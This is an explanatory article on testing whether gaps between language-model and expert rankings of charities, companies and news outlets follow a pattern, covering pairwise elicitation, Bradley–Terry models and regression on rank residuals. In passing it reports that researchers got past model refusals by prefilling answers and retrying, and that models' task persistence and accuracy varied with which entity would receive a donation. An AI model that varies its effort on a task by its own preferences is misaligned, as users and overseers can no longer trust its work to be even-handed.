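# Testing whether gaps between language-model and expert rankings of organizations follow a pattern

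## What is being compared, and what could a pattern in the gaps mean?

A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. People ask these programs which charity to give to, which shares to buy and which news outlets to trust, and together the answers form a ranking of organizations. Charity evaluators, rating agencies and panels of fact-checkers publish rankings of the same organizations, so a researcher can compare the two.

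The model's and the experts' rankings will differ, and it matters to anyone who relies on the model whether they differ in a regular way. If the model places some charities too high and others too low without any pattern, its errors will partly cancel out over many users, but if it consistently places American charities higher than the experts do, it will push donations toward them. To check for a pattern, a researcher computes the disagreement for each organization and tests whether it rises or falls with a recorded characteristic, such as size, age, country or political association. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done all of this for charities or companies, so the evidence has to come from the several studies that have done parts of it.

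### Getting a ranking out of a model

The usual method is pairwise choice. The researcher gives the model two names, asks which organization does more good (or is more credible, or safer to lend to), tells it to answer with only the name, and repeats this for every pair. With n organizations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 72 organizations take 2,556 questions. A set of 1,000 would take almost half a million, so the researcher would have to use a sample of the pairs. Asking the model to rank the whole set in one list, or to score each organization separately on a scale such as 1 to 9, takes fewer questions.

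Direct scores are known to bunch on a few numbers. This is a particular problem for rankings, because fifty charities that all score 8 cannot be put in order. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on political texts that people had already judged in pairs, including campaign advertisements judged by how negative they were. The models' direct scores bunched, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise choices gave better measurements. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, worked better still, but vendors do not always disclose those probabilities.

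A model's choice between two options can also depend on which comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found a milder problem in large models when they used multiple-choice questions with a right answer. As they moved the right answer among the four positions, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by up to 57 percentage points, while that of GPT-5.2 varied by between 2 and 8, depending on the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed for models that reason at length before answering. The two results are probably compatible, because a model that can work out the right answer will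 choose it in any position, whereas order can more easily influence a choice between two decent summaries or two respectable charities.

The remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the results. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how models take on traits from characters in stories, does this with 24 pairs of invented charities. It also records the probability of each answer instead of the answer itself, so a near-tie appears as a probability close to one half. Ordered lists need similar care. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found that when models reorder lists of recommendations, the order in which they receive the candidates can change the resulting ranking.

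A forced choice also produces an answer where the model may have no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. When they allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", the models gave one of these in 48% to 100% of comparisons. They then compared each model's ranking of the values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in concrete dilemmas. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For a large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once they used neutral answers to filter out weak preferences from the abstract comparisons. Forcing a choice therefore probably creates some of the order in any forced ranking, presumably most of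 all in the middle, where organizations are hardest to tell apart.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into a ranking, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each organization *i* has a strength *z*, and the probability that the judge picks *i* over *j* is

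$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose charity A has a strength of 1.1 and charity B a strength of 0. Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, the judge should pick A in 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of comparisons.

Researchers use the formula to estimate the strengths from the choices. A computer searches for the strengths that make those choices most probable. Researchers can then rank two organizations that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same organizations.

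Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same kind of strength in other units. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts strength to Elo by multiplying it by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding 1500. On that scale, charity A would be about 191 points above charity B. The 1500 is a convention, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Chess-style Elo updates the ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) supplements its Elo ratings with Bradley–Terry for this reason.

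### How stable are model rankings?

The best demonstration comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues showed five leading models pairs of entities, drawn from 72 that a person could donate to, and asked which of the two had the more positive impact on the world. They asked about each of the 2,556 pairs five times, three times in one order and twice in the other, for 12,780 questions per model.

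Their version of Elo does not depend on the order of the comparisons. Every entity starts each repetition at 1500, and one update at the end adds 32 points for every win above the number expected against equal opponents. An entity that won all 71 of its comparisons would finish at 2,636. The score is a rescaled count of wins. Because every entity met every other equally often, Bradley–Terry would have produced the same ranking, apart from any differences caused by a few invalid answers.

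The researchers then asked the same models to rank 36 of the 72 entities directly in a list. They did this five times with the names shuffled and took each entity's median place. The rank correlation between the list and the pairwise ranking was .91 or .92 for every model. In another test, a simulated user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. The ranking based on this advice correlated with the original one at .94 to .98 across all 72 entities. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations ran from .80 to .91.

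To check whether the models were falling back on a trivial ordering, Slama and colleagues asked them to sort the names alphabetically. The pairwise and direct methods then agreed almost perfectly (.999 or above), and the alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the order by impact (.06 to .09). This rules out alphabetical order as the explanation, but the models could still have relied on other superficial cues in the names.

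Anyone repeating the exercise will encounter refusals. Models often declined to choose, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer (prefilling) and repeated a failed question up to 100 times. On the donation questions, models took more attempts for entities they ranked low, with correlations between .57 and .83. Dropping the refused questions would therefore remove more data about the bottom of the ranking than about the top.

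It is less clear how far the rankings shape behaviour beyond advice. Two models answered reading questions slightly more accurately when a correct answer would supposedly earn a donation for an entity they ranked high. One was slightly less accurate for such entities, and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks, but their study had little statistical power to detect one. *Value Leakage* (July 2026), however, reports that how long models persisted in a task depended on who would receive the donation.

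The institute's study had no expert benchmark. All of its correlations compare rankings from the same model, and a model can produce similar rankings each time even if they are very odd. Outsiders can't add a benchmark afterwards because the published prompts replace the type of entity with a placeholder and the five models are identified only by letters.

### What the experts measure

Expert rankings measure different things. Evaluators such as Charity Navigator, in the United States, score charities. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), an experiment on how groups share out donations, included only charities with a Charity Navigator score above 90%. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Sustainability ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, but their scales can run in opposite directions. *Fund Competition under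 Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) notes that MSCI gives higher scores to better companies, while Sustainalytics gives higher scores to companies with more unmanaged risk. A researcher who overlooks this difference will rank companies in reverse and get the gaps wrong. Market value reflects the pooled judgement of investors, but it also tracks fame. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) uses it as a stand-in for how familiar a company is likely to be to a model. For news outlets, NewsGuard rates reliability against a structured set of criteria, and Media Bias/Fact Check sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility, which leaves many ties.

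An outside ranking need not come from experts. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) took its baseline from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users made 1.8 million pairwise choices among 7,530 people, things and concepts. Such a ranking is useful because it has the same form as the model's, but it measures popular opinion rather than merit.

### Correlation, regression and residuals

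Five invented charities are enough to introduce the statistics. Ranks here count upwards, so 5 is the best.

| Charity | Size | Expert rank | Model rank | Rank gap | Predicted model rank | Rank residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | small | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| W | large | 4 | 5 | +1 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| X | small | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Y | small | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Z | large | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1.4 | +0.6 |

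The rank gap is the model's rank minus the expert rank. The rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. For ranks without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared gaps and n is the number of organizations. Here D is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which means the model and the experts largely agree.

Regression finds the straight line that predicts one quantity from another with the smallest total squared error. For these charities, the line is predicted model rank = 0.6 + 0.8 × expert rank. The rank residual is the model's rank minus the predicted rank. A positive residual means that the model ranks the charity more favourably than its expert rank predicts. Charity W has an expert rank of 4, so its predicted model rank is 3.8. Its actual model rank is 5, which gives a residual of +1.2.

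An attribute is any recorded property that might explain the residuals. In the table, the attribute is size, and the residuals rise with it: the two large charities average +0.9 and the three small ones average −0.6. For an attribute that takes many values, such as annual income, a second regression can check for a pattern by predicting the residual from the attribute. If the residuals rise or fall with an attribute by more than chance would produce, there is a systematic skew. This term describes how the two lists differ, without implying that either is at fault.

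### Four readings of a pattern

Suppose a proper study of several hundred charities finds, as in the toy example, that large charities rank higher in the model ranking than their expert ranks predict. This result has four possible interpretations, and more than one can be true at once.

The obvious explanation is that the model is skewed toward large charities, perhaps because they appear more often in the text it learned from. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), a study of models as investment analysts, found comparable preferences for particular sectors. These varied a good deal between models, and GPT-4.1 was almost indifferent to company size. Variation between models is useful because if two models are compared with the same expert ranking and only one departs from it by size, the experts cannot fully explain the gaps. But a preference for large charities is not necessarily an error, since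 they might deserve their places for reasons that the experts leave out of their scores. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, similarly concedes that a researcher's affiliation can carry real information about resources and track record.

The same residuals would also appear if the experts were skewed. A gap for large charities could mean that the model ranks them too high or that the experts, who do err and disagree with one another, rank them too low. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that models judge right-leaning news outlets more harshly than NewsGuard does, but that comparison alone does not show which of the two is off. Gaps are also hard to interpret when the model has picked up a human bias. The audit of peer review found that institutional prestige swayed the models, but no human reviewers read the same manuscripts, so the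 audit could not establish whether the models exaggerated the human bias, copied it or softened it.

A pattern could also appear when neither ranking is skewed, because the two measure different things. In *UniRank* (2026), a language model estimated university rankings from anonymized research data. It placed Yale around 300th in the world, while Times Higher Education, whose ranking it was meant to reproduce, had Yale 10th. Yale's recent papers attract far fewer citations than MIT's, so the estimate was reasonable given the data. *UniRank* attributes the error to reputation, which the data did not include. If the same happened to other famous universities, the residuals would fall as fame rose, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model was biased against them.

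The design of sustainability ratings can produce such a pattern. The MSCI score that *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) uses rates each company against others in its own industry, so a well-run oil company can outscore a mediocre software firm. A model asked which of the two is more sustainable, with no mention of industry, may well choose the software firm. The residuals would then vary by sector because of how the question was worded. This explanation deserves attention because the question put to the model is often very broad ("the most positive impact on the world"), while expert scores are usually narrow.

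Finally, the pattern may be due to chance. In the table, the two large charities have the two highest residuals. There are ten ways to pick two charities out of five, so this would happen one time in ten even if size had nothing to do with the residuals. A researcher who also tried age, country and sector would be more likely to find at least one such pattern by chance.

### Why a stable ranking does not settle it

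The institute's correlations of .91 and above do little to rule out any of these readings, because they measure reliability, not validity. Measurement theory, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets it out, divides errors into random and systematic ones. Repeating a question reduces only the random errors. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error, so a high figure means that the model gives much the same ranking each time. Validity is whether the ranking measures what it is supposed to measure. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people readily but wrongly infer validity from reliability.

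In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. When an edit changed only the style, the models kept their verdict about 95% of the time. When a small edit changed the correct verdict, they changed theirs only 32% of the time, which suggests that much of their consistency was insensitivity to the edits. The institute's study also shows that a stable ranking need not reflect merit, since the models' most stable ranking, at .999, was the alphabetical control, which had nothing to do with merit.

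The gaps between the model's and the experts' rankings will recur at every repetition if the model has a fixed prejudice in favour of large charities, if it judges charities perfectly while the experts misjudge them, or if the two rankings measure different things. Stable results help rule out chance only where it comes from the model's answers varying between repetitions. The rest depends on how many organizations there are and which ones are in the sample. Asking about the five charities in the table a thousand times would establish their model ranks, but the two large ones would still have a one-in-ten probability of coming out ahead by luck.

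## How is a rank residual computed and regressed on attributes?

We need a slightly larger example than the five charities used to define a residual to show how the choice of method changes the result. This one has eight invented organizations, A to H. A higher rank is again better, so A, with an expert rank of 8, is the experts' favourite.

| Organization | Size | Expert rank | Model rank | Rank gap | Predicted model rank | Rank residual |
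|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 8 | 6 | −2 | 6.92 | −0.92 |
| B | large | 7 | 8 | +1 | 6.23 | +1.77 |
| C | small | 6 | 4 | −2 | 5.54 | −1.54 |
| D | large | 5 | 7 | +2 | 4.85 | +2.15 |
| E | small | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4.15 | −2.15 |
| F | large | 3 | 5 | +2 | 3.46 | +1.54 |
| G | small | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.77 | −1.77 |
| H | large | 1 | 3 | +2 | 2.08 | +0.92 |

The squared rank gaps add up to 26, so the rank correlation (Spearman's correlation, to give it its full name) is 1 − (6 × 26)/(8 × 63), or .69. The straight line that best predicts the model rank is

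$$\text{predicted model rank} = 1.39 + 0.69 \times \text{expert rank}$$

The slope equals the correlation because both columns hold the numbers 1 to 8 and so have the same spread. The 1.39 makes the line pass through the average of both columns, 4.5. B's residual is 8 − 6.23, or +1.77 (the table uses unrounded figures). The four large organizations have an average residual of +1.60 and the four small ones −1.60, a difference of 3.19 places.

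### Why not simply use the gap?

The rank gap is easier to explain than the residual and gives a similar answer here, averaging +1.75 for the large organizations and −1.75 for the small ones. But the gap is related to the expert rank by construction. The model can't rank the experts' top organization any higher or their bottom one any lower, so any disagreement tends to produce negative gaps near the top of the experts' list and positive gaps near the bottom.

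The strength of this relationship follows from the correlation between the two rankings. Call that correlation ρ and let both rankings have the same standard deviation s. The covariance of the gap with the expert rank is ρs² − s², or −(1 − ρ)s², and the variance of the gap is 2(1 − ρ)s². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\text{corr(gap, expert rank)} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

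In the example this is −.39. It would be −.50 if the rankings correlated at .5 and −.71 if they were uncorrelated, and it disappears only when they agree perfectly.

Because of this correlation, any attribute that correlates with the expert rank will also tend to correlate with the gap. Suppose that experts tend to rank older charities higher, so that age and expert rank correlate at .6, and that age has no relationship to the model's ranking beyond what the expert rank already predicts. With ρ at .69, age will still correlate with the gap at −.6 × .39, or about −.24. A researcher with several hundred charities would probably report that the model is biased against old ones. The rank residual avoids this error because the regression removes everything that the expert rank linearly predicts, so the correlation between age and the residual would be zero, apart from chance.

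The gap still shows how many places a charity would gain or lose if donors switched from the experts' list to the model's. It can also safely be the outcome of a regression that includes the expert rank as a predictor, because subtracting the expert rank from the outcome lowers the expert rank's coefficient by exactly 1 and does not change the others.

### One regression or two

Regressing the residuals on size is a two-step method: one regression removes the expert rank, and another looks for size in what remains. The alternative is a single regression of the model rank on the expert rank and size together. For the eight organizations it gives

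$$\text{predicted model rank} = -1 + 0.85 \times \text{expert rank} + 3.35 \times \text{large}$$

where "large" is 1 for a large organization and 0 for a small one. The effect of size is now 3.35 places instead of 3.19.

The methods give different effects of size because each uses a different slope on the expert rank, which is the number of model places that correspond to one expert place. On average, the large organizations stand 2.5 places higher than the small ones in the model ranking (5.75 against 3.25) and one place lower in the expert ranking (4 against 5). The effect of size is therefore 2.5 places plus the slope.

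| Method | Value of one expert place | Effect of size | Squared error left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank gap regressed on size | 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Rank residual regressed on size | 0.69 | 3.19 | 1.62 |
| One regression with both | 0.85 | 3.35 | 0.60 |

Using the gap means assuming that one expert place is always worth one model place. The two-step method instead uses 0.69, the slope of a line fitted without accounting for size. That line is too flat because the organizations the model favours stand slightly lower on the expert list, which pulls that end of the line toward better model ranks. The single regression compares organizations of similar size, and one more expert place goes with 0.85 more model places among both the four large organizations and the four small ones.

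The size of the two-step error has a simple formula. Suppose that the model rank M depends on the expert rank E and size S:

$$M = a + bE + cS + e$$

where e is a leftover unrelated to either. Size can be split into the part that E predicts and a remainder, S*. Regressing M on E alone removes everything E can predict, including its share of size, so the residual is cS* + e. The second regression divides the covariance of this residual with S by the variance of S. The covariance is c times the variance of S*, and the variance of S* is (1 − R²) times the variance of S, where R² is the squared correlation between size and expert rank. So

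$$\text{two-step effect} = c\,(1 - R^2)$$

In the example, size and expert rank correlate at −.22, so R² is 1/21 and the two-step method reduces the estimate from 3.35 to 3.35 × 20/21, or 3.19. The loss is small here, but it grows with the square of the correlation. The method misses a quarter of the effect at a correlation of .5 and 64% at .8. If large charities tend to do well with the experts, as seems plausible, the method will understate the model's skew toward them. With a single attribute, the error always pulls the estimate toward zero and can't change its sign.

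Astronomers have run into the same problem when measuring distances with Type Ia supernovae, a type of exploding star. They correct each supernova's brightness for how long its light lasts and for its colour, and many then regressed the remaining differences in brightness on the mass of the star's galaxy. Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, derived the same shrinkage for this procedure and showed that it also inflates the scatter of the final residuals, as in the table above. In five sets of real supernovae, the duration of the light and the mass of the galaxy correlated at between −.25 and −.37. In simulations based on those data, the two-step estimate had to be multiplied by 1.11 to 1.30 in four of the sets, and by 2.07 in the fifth, to recover the true value.

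### How common the error is, and how to avoid it

Quade's rank analysis of covariance is a respectable precedent for the two-step method. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Nonparametric Analysis of Covariance (Quade's Method)* describes how the researcher ranks the outcome and the covariates across all groups together, regresses the outcome ranks on the covariate ranks, and compares the residuals between groups. The method does little harm when the groups have similar covariates, as they do on average in a randomized experiment, because R² is then close to zero. Charities' sizes are not randomly assigned, so groups of charities that differ in size may not have similar covariates.

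*On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found that 8% of the papers published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999, and 2% of those in *Ecology*, compared groups by their residuals. It argues that researchers should never do this in place of a single regression. One of its objections concerns degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated from them. With eight organizations, software that regresses the residuals on an attribute counts two estimated quantities and reports six degrees of freedom. But the researcher has already estimated the slope on the expert rank to get the residuals, so there are only five.

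The fullest treatment comes from accounting, where researchers often predict a figure such as a company's investment, call the residual "abnormal investment", and regress it on the company's characteristics. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that this typically biases the coefficients and their standard errors, and that the bias depends on how strongly the predictors correlate. The bias can lead researchers to miss real effects or report false ones. They examined four common settings in accounting research, found significant bias in many of them, and offered three solutions.

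A course page based on their paper, Masschelein's *Generated Independent*, demonstrates three remedies on simulated data:

- run one regression with all the predictors;
- keep the two steps, but include the predictor from the first step again in the second;
- remove the first predictor from both the outcome and the attribute, then regress one set of residuals on the other.

All three gave an estimate of 1.294 on the same 1,000 simulated observations, while the uncorrected two-step method gave 0.938. The true effect was 1, so the uncorrected method came closer in this sample, but only by luck. For the eight organizations, adding the expert rank to the second regression likewise raises the coefficient on size, from 3.19 to 3.35. The expert rank gets a coefficient of 0.16, which is the amount by which the first regression understated the slope on expert rank.

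The third remedy works because a predictor's coefficient in a regression with several predictors equals the coefficient from a simple regression of the residualized outcome on the residualized predictor. This result, the *Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem*, dates from the 1930s. The usual procedure residualizes only the outcome. Residualizing only the attribute does produce the right coefficient, but *Controls, Not Shocks* (Lloyd and Manuel, 2024) points out that its standard error is too large, because the outcome still contains all the variation that the expert rank could have explained. For the eight organizations, this version also gives 3.35 places, but the ordinary standard error is more than five times as large as in the single regression.

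With several attributes, the direction of the error is no longer predictable. Masschelein also simulated a case in which an extra predictor in the second step raised the outcome but correlated negatively with both the attribute of interest and the first-step variable. Across 1,000 samples of 100 observations, the two-step estimate averaged 1.10 and the one-step estimate 1.02, against a true value of 1. The effect was also significant more often with the two-step method, in 21% of samples against 17%. Studies of rankings normally include several related attributes, such as income, age and country, so researchers who use residuals cannot assume that the reported effects are conservative.

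Researchers may also want to know whether the model disagrees with the experts more about some organizations than about others, in either direction. For instance, it might rank obscure charities erratically. To test this, researchers can regress the absolute residuals on the attribute. In the example, this test finds no difference because the absolute residuals average 1.60 in both groups. But Chen, Hribar and Melessa show in *On the Use of Absolute Residuals as Dependent Variables in Accounting Research* that this approach can also inflate or shrink the coefficients, so it needs its own correction.

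The estimates should come from the single regression, but the residuals are still useful for description. Listing the ten organizations with the largest residuals is often the quickest way to see where a model's ranking differs most from the experts', and the list may suggest attributes that nobody had thought to record.

### A list has a fixed number of places

Unlike ordinary measurements, ranks also depend on one another. The model ranks of eight organizations always add up to 36. If the model's assessment of H improved and H moved from 3 to 5, C and F would each fall by one place, even if the model's assessment of them had not changed. The effect of 3.35 places is therefore purely relative, and the ranks cannot show whether the model overrates large organizations or underrates small ones.

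The fixed total also makes the residuals depend on one another. In a random ordering of n organizations, any two ranks have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −.14 for eight organizations and −.002 for 500. As the list grows, the correlation between any two ranks becomes negligible, but the number of pairs increases, so the combined effect does not vanish.

The ends of the list also limit how far an organization can move. A's predicted model rank is 6.92, so its residual can't exceed +1.08 but could be as low as −5.92. For H the limits are reversed. If a model favours famous charities and the experts already place most of them near the top, the model can't rank them much higher, and the regression will underestimate the favour. A straight line doesn't account for these limits either, so the single regression predicts a model rank of 8.3 for B in a list of 8.

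Both the two-step method and the basic single regression assume that the slope on expert rank is the same for large and small organizations, so that the effect of size is the same along the whole list. In the example, the slope is exactly 0.85 in both groups. With real data, this assumption is worth checking by adding the product of expert rank and size as another predictor, which allows the slopes to differ.

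A difference of 3.35 places also matters much more in a list of eight organizations than in a list of 500. To compare results across lists of different lengths, a researcher can divide each rank by the number of organizations in the list. For the list of eight, the effect becomes 0.42, or 42% of the length of the list.

### Standard errors for ranks

A coefficient needs a standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary across new samples of organizations. Regression software reports one by default, but many researchers prefer a "robust" version, which allows the scatter around the line to differ from one part of the data to another. Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2026), in *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions*, prove that neither standard error is generally correct when both the outcome and a predictor are ranks.

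Their reason is that a rank is itself an estimate. B has a model rank of 8 because none of the other seven organizations in this sample scored higher. In a different sample, B might have a rank of 5 with the same score. The standard formulas ignore this error because they treat the ranks as fixed. A larger sample does not fix this, because the error in the ranks shrinks no faster than the ordinary sampling error and so remains a noticeable share of the total.

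The usual standard errors can be too large or too small, depending on how the two rankings are related. They are correct in large samples when the rankings are unrelated. As the rankings approach perfect agreement, the usual variance can be too large by any factor. With other patterns of dependence, it can be well below the correct value, which makes chance results look convincing.

Chetverikov and Wilhelm show the consequences in data on 664 pairs of German parents and children, where they regressed the child's income rank on the parent's. For the state of Mecklenburg-West Pomerania, the ordinary standard error of the slope was almost twice the correct one. They then compared the state with 741 local areas in the United States, ordered by social mobility. The correct confidence interval placed it among the 12 least mobile, but the ordinary interval could only place it 130th or lower. For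 Rhineland-Palatinate, the ordinary standard error of another measure, the expected rank of a child from a poorer family, was 27% too small. The robust standard errors were close to the correct ones throughout these data, but the theory does not guarantee this.

Few researchers have taken this into account. Chetverikov and Wilhelm searched four leading economics journals from January 2013 to February 2024 and found 62 articles that used ranks in regressions. These articles contained 153 regressions, counting each combination of specification, estimator and type of standard error in a paper as one. Of the 40 with ranks on both sides, 21 had no standard errors and 13 had ordinary or unspecified ones. Five used clustered standard errors, which allow for related observations, and only one used a bootstrap.

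The bootstrap is one of the two recommended solutions. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original organizations, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then computes new ranks from the underlying scores, reruns the regression, and repeats the whole process many times. The spread of the resulting coefficients measures the uncertainty of the original estimate. The ranks must be recomputed for each sample because reusing the original ones would leave out the error that the bootstrap is supposed to capture.

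The other solution is to use a formula for the correct standard error. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements it in a package for the statistical language R. The command for the present problem would be close to `lmranks(r(model) ~ r(expert) + size + age)`, where `r()` converts scores into ranks. A similar example in the paper uses simulated data on 3,894 families to regress the child's income rank on the parent's income rank, gender and race. Among children of the same gender whose parents had the same income rank, Black children ranked 8.8 percentile points lower than Hispanic children, with a standard error of 2.1. If model scores replaced the children's incomes and expert scores replaced the parents', the coefficient on an attribute such as size would measure a skew in the model's ranking. The researcher has to remove organizations with missing data before running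 the command, because dropping them after ranking would leave some ranks missing.

Both solutions are designed for large samples, so neither would be trustworthy with eight organizations. They also assume that the organizations are a random sample from a larger population, which isn't true when a study covers every organization of interest. Judging whether the size effect in the example could have arisen by chance requires a different kind of test.

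### When the experts give the same grade

Expert ratings often contain ties, especially when the rater uses only a few categories. Three common methods give tied organizations the lowest, highest, or average of the places they share. The choice of method can change the regression slope considerably.

If the experts had only divided the eight organizations into "high" (A and B) and "low" (the other six), the researcher would have to choose how to rank the ties. Giving each tied organization the lowest of the places its group shares produces expert ranks of 7 for the high group and 1 for the low group. Using the highest place produces 8 and 6, and using the average produces 7.5 and 3.5. The model ranks average 7 for A and B and 3.67 for the rest. The slope is the difference between the two groups' average model ranks divided by the difference between their expert ranks, so it is 0.56, 1.67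 or 0.83, depending only on how the researcher handled the ties. The correlation is the same in all three cases and, unlike the slope, cannot exceed 1.

The same sensitivity appears in real data. Chetverikov and Wilhelm compared the education of fathers and sons in India, which the survey recorded in only seven levels. For sons born around 1985, the slope was 0.42 when tied people received the lowest shared rank and 0.65 when they received the highest. The rank correlation stayed close to .5 under every rule for handling ties. They see no strong reason to prefer any one rule, and suggest that researchers could average the results across rules or break ties at random.

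The choice of rule for ties matters somewhat less in a study of skew, which is mainly about the attributes and not the slope on the expert rank. With only two expert grades, changing the rule rescales the expert variable and leaves the coefficient on size the same, but with three or more grades that coefficient can change. A simple precaution is to enter each grade as its own category instead of converting the grades to ranks. The regression then compares organizations that received the same grade and needs no rule for ties on the expert side.

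### Putting the attributes into the pairwise model

Many of these difficulties arise because the researcher has turned the model's choices into ranks. An alternative is to work with the choices directly. Instead of estimating the Bradley–Terry strengths first and explaining them afterwards, the researcher can make them depend on the expert score and the attributes from the start:

$$z_i = \beta E_i + \gamma S_i + U_i$$

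Here E is the expert score, S is size, and U is whatever else makes the model favour or disfavour organization *i*. The logarithm of the odds that the model picks *i* over *j* is then

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta(E_i - E_j) + \gamma(S_i - S_j) + (U_i - U_j)$$

The coefficient γ measures the skew toward large organizations. If γ is 1.1 and two charities have the same expert score and the same U, the model will pick the large one about 75% of the time. Dividing γ by β converts the skew into expert points, which many readers will find easier to interpret than a number of places in the ranking. If β is 0.055, so that each expert point adds 0.055 to a charity's strength, being large raises that strength as much as 20 extra points from the experts.

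*Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the guide to a software package that fits such models, explains that the term U allows organizations with identical attributes to differ in strength and makes comparisons that share an organization correlated. Without U, the 2,556 pairs formed from 72 organizations would count as independent pieces of evidence about size, and the standard error of γ would be far too small. For example, if the model ranks one large charity highly for reasons unrelated to size, that charity will win most of its 71 comparisons, and each win would count as separate evidence that the model favors large charities.

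The effect of size cannot be estimated if every organization also has its own freely estimated strength. Raising γ by 1 and lowering the strength of every large organization by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses a French website where people choose between the answers of two chatbots. It adds differences in presentation, such as length and formatting, to a Bradley–Terry model with a separate strength for each chatbot. This works because the same chatbot's answers can vary in length and formatting from one comparison to the next, while a charity's size is the same in every question.

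*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static covariates, which belong to the object, from dynamic ones, which belong to the comparison. The order in which the two names are presented to the model is dynamic, so a researcher can add a term for it and estimate the advantage of being named first together with the other terms. This is useful when some questions were asked in only one order. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) also includes presentation order among the factors that can influence a judge, along with time limits and the judge's background.

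Analyzing choices instead of ranks preserves the difference between a narrow preference and an overwhelming one. Strengths, unlike ranks, have no upper or lower limit, and a gain for one organization does not automatically push another down. Ties in the expert scores also need no special rule. Like the regression on ranks, however, this approach wrongly treats the expert score as free of error.

The method can fail, however, when the model is too consistent. Suppose the model always chose whichever of two organizations it ranked higher. The combination 0.85 × expert rank + 3.35 × large puts all eight organizations in the model's order. Multiplying both coefficients by any number above one would keep that order and make the observed choices more probable, and larger multipliers would make them more probable still. Without U, the estimates would therefore grow without limit. One solution is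 to record the probabilities of the answers, as *Story Imprinting* does. The researcher can then regress the log odds for each pair directly on the differences in expert score and size. If the vendor does not disclose probabilities, a penalty on large coefficients will keep the estimates finite, but their size will depend partly on the strength of the penalty.

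## How are the attributes measured, and which one is at work when several go together?

The invented charities were simply large or small, but real ones have an income, a founding date, a headquarters and a reputation, and the researcher has to turn each into a number or a category before running the regression. The attributes also tend to go together. Large charities are often old, famous and based in rich countries, so a model that favours famous charities will appear to favour large ones too.

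### Sector and size

Sector is categorical, so the regression has a coefficient for every sector but one, each measuring the difference from the sector left out. The main decision is how fine to make the categories. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested several Qwen models by having them choose the better investment from pairs drawn from about 150 American companies. Eight broad sectors explained 16% to 31% of the variation in preferences, depending on the model, while 27 narrower industries explained 52% to 67%.

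Part of that increase comes simply from using more groups. With only five or six companies per industry, each industry's average partly reflects the peculiarities of its members, so 27 random groups would explain about 17% of the variation by chance (26/149), compared with about 5% for eight groups. Industry still matters a good deal after correcting for this, but a study of 150 companies can't estimate 26 industry coefficients precisely.

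Broad categories, by contrast, can hide differences between the kinds of organizations they contain. The standard American classification of nonprofits has 26 major groups within ten broad categories, and the broad category for health contains both hospitals and medical research funds. If a model ranks research funds higher than experts do and hospitals lower, the two gaps will partly cancel out. Some organizations, such as the Red Cross, also belong in several categories.

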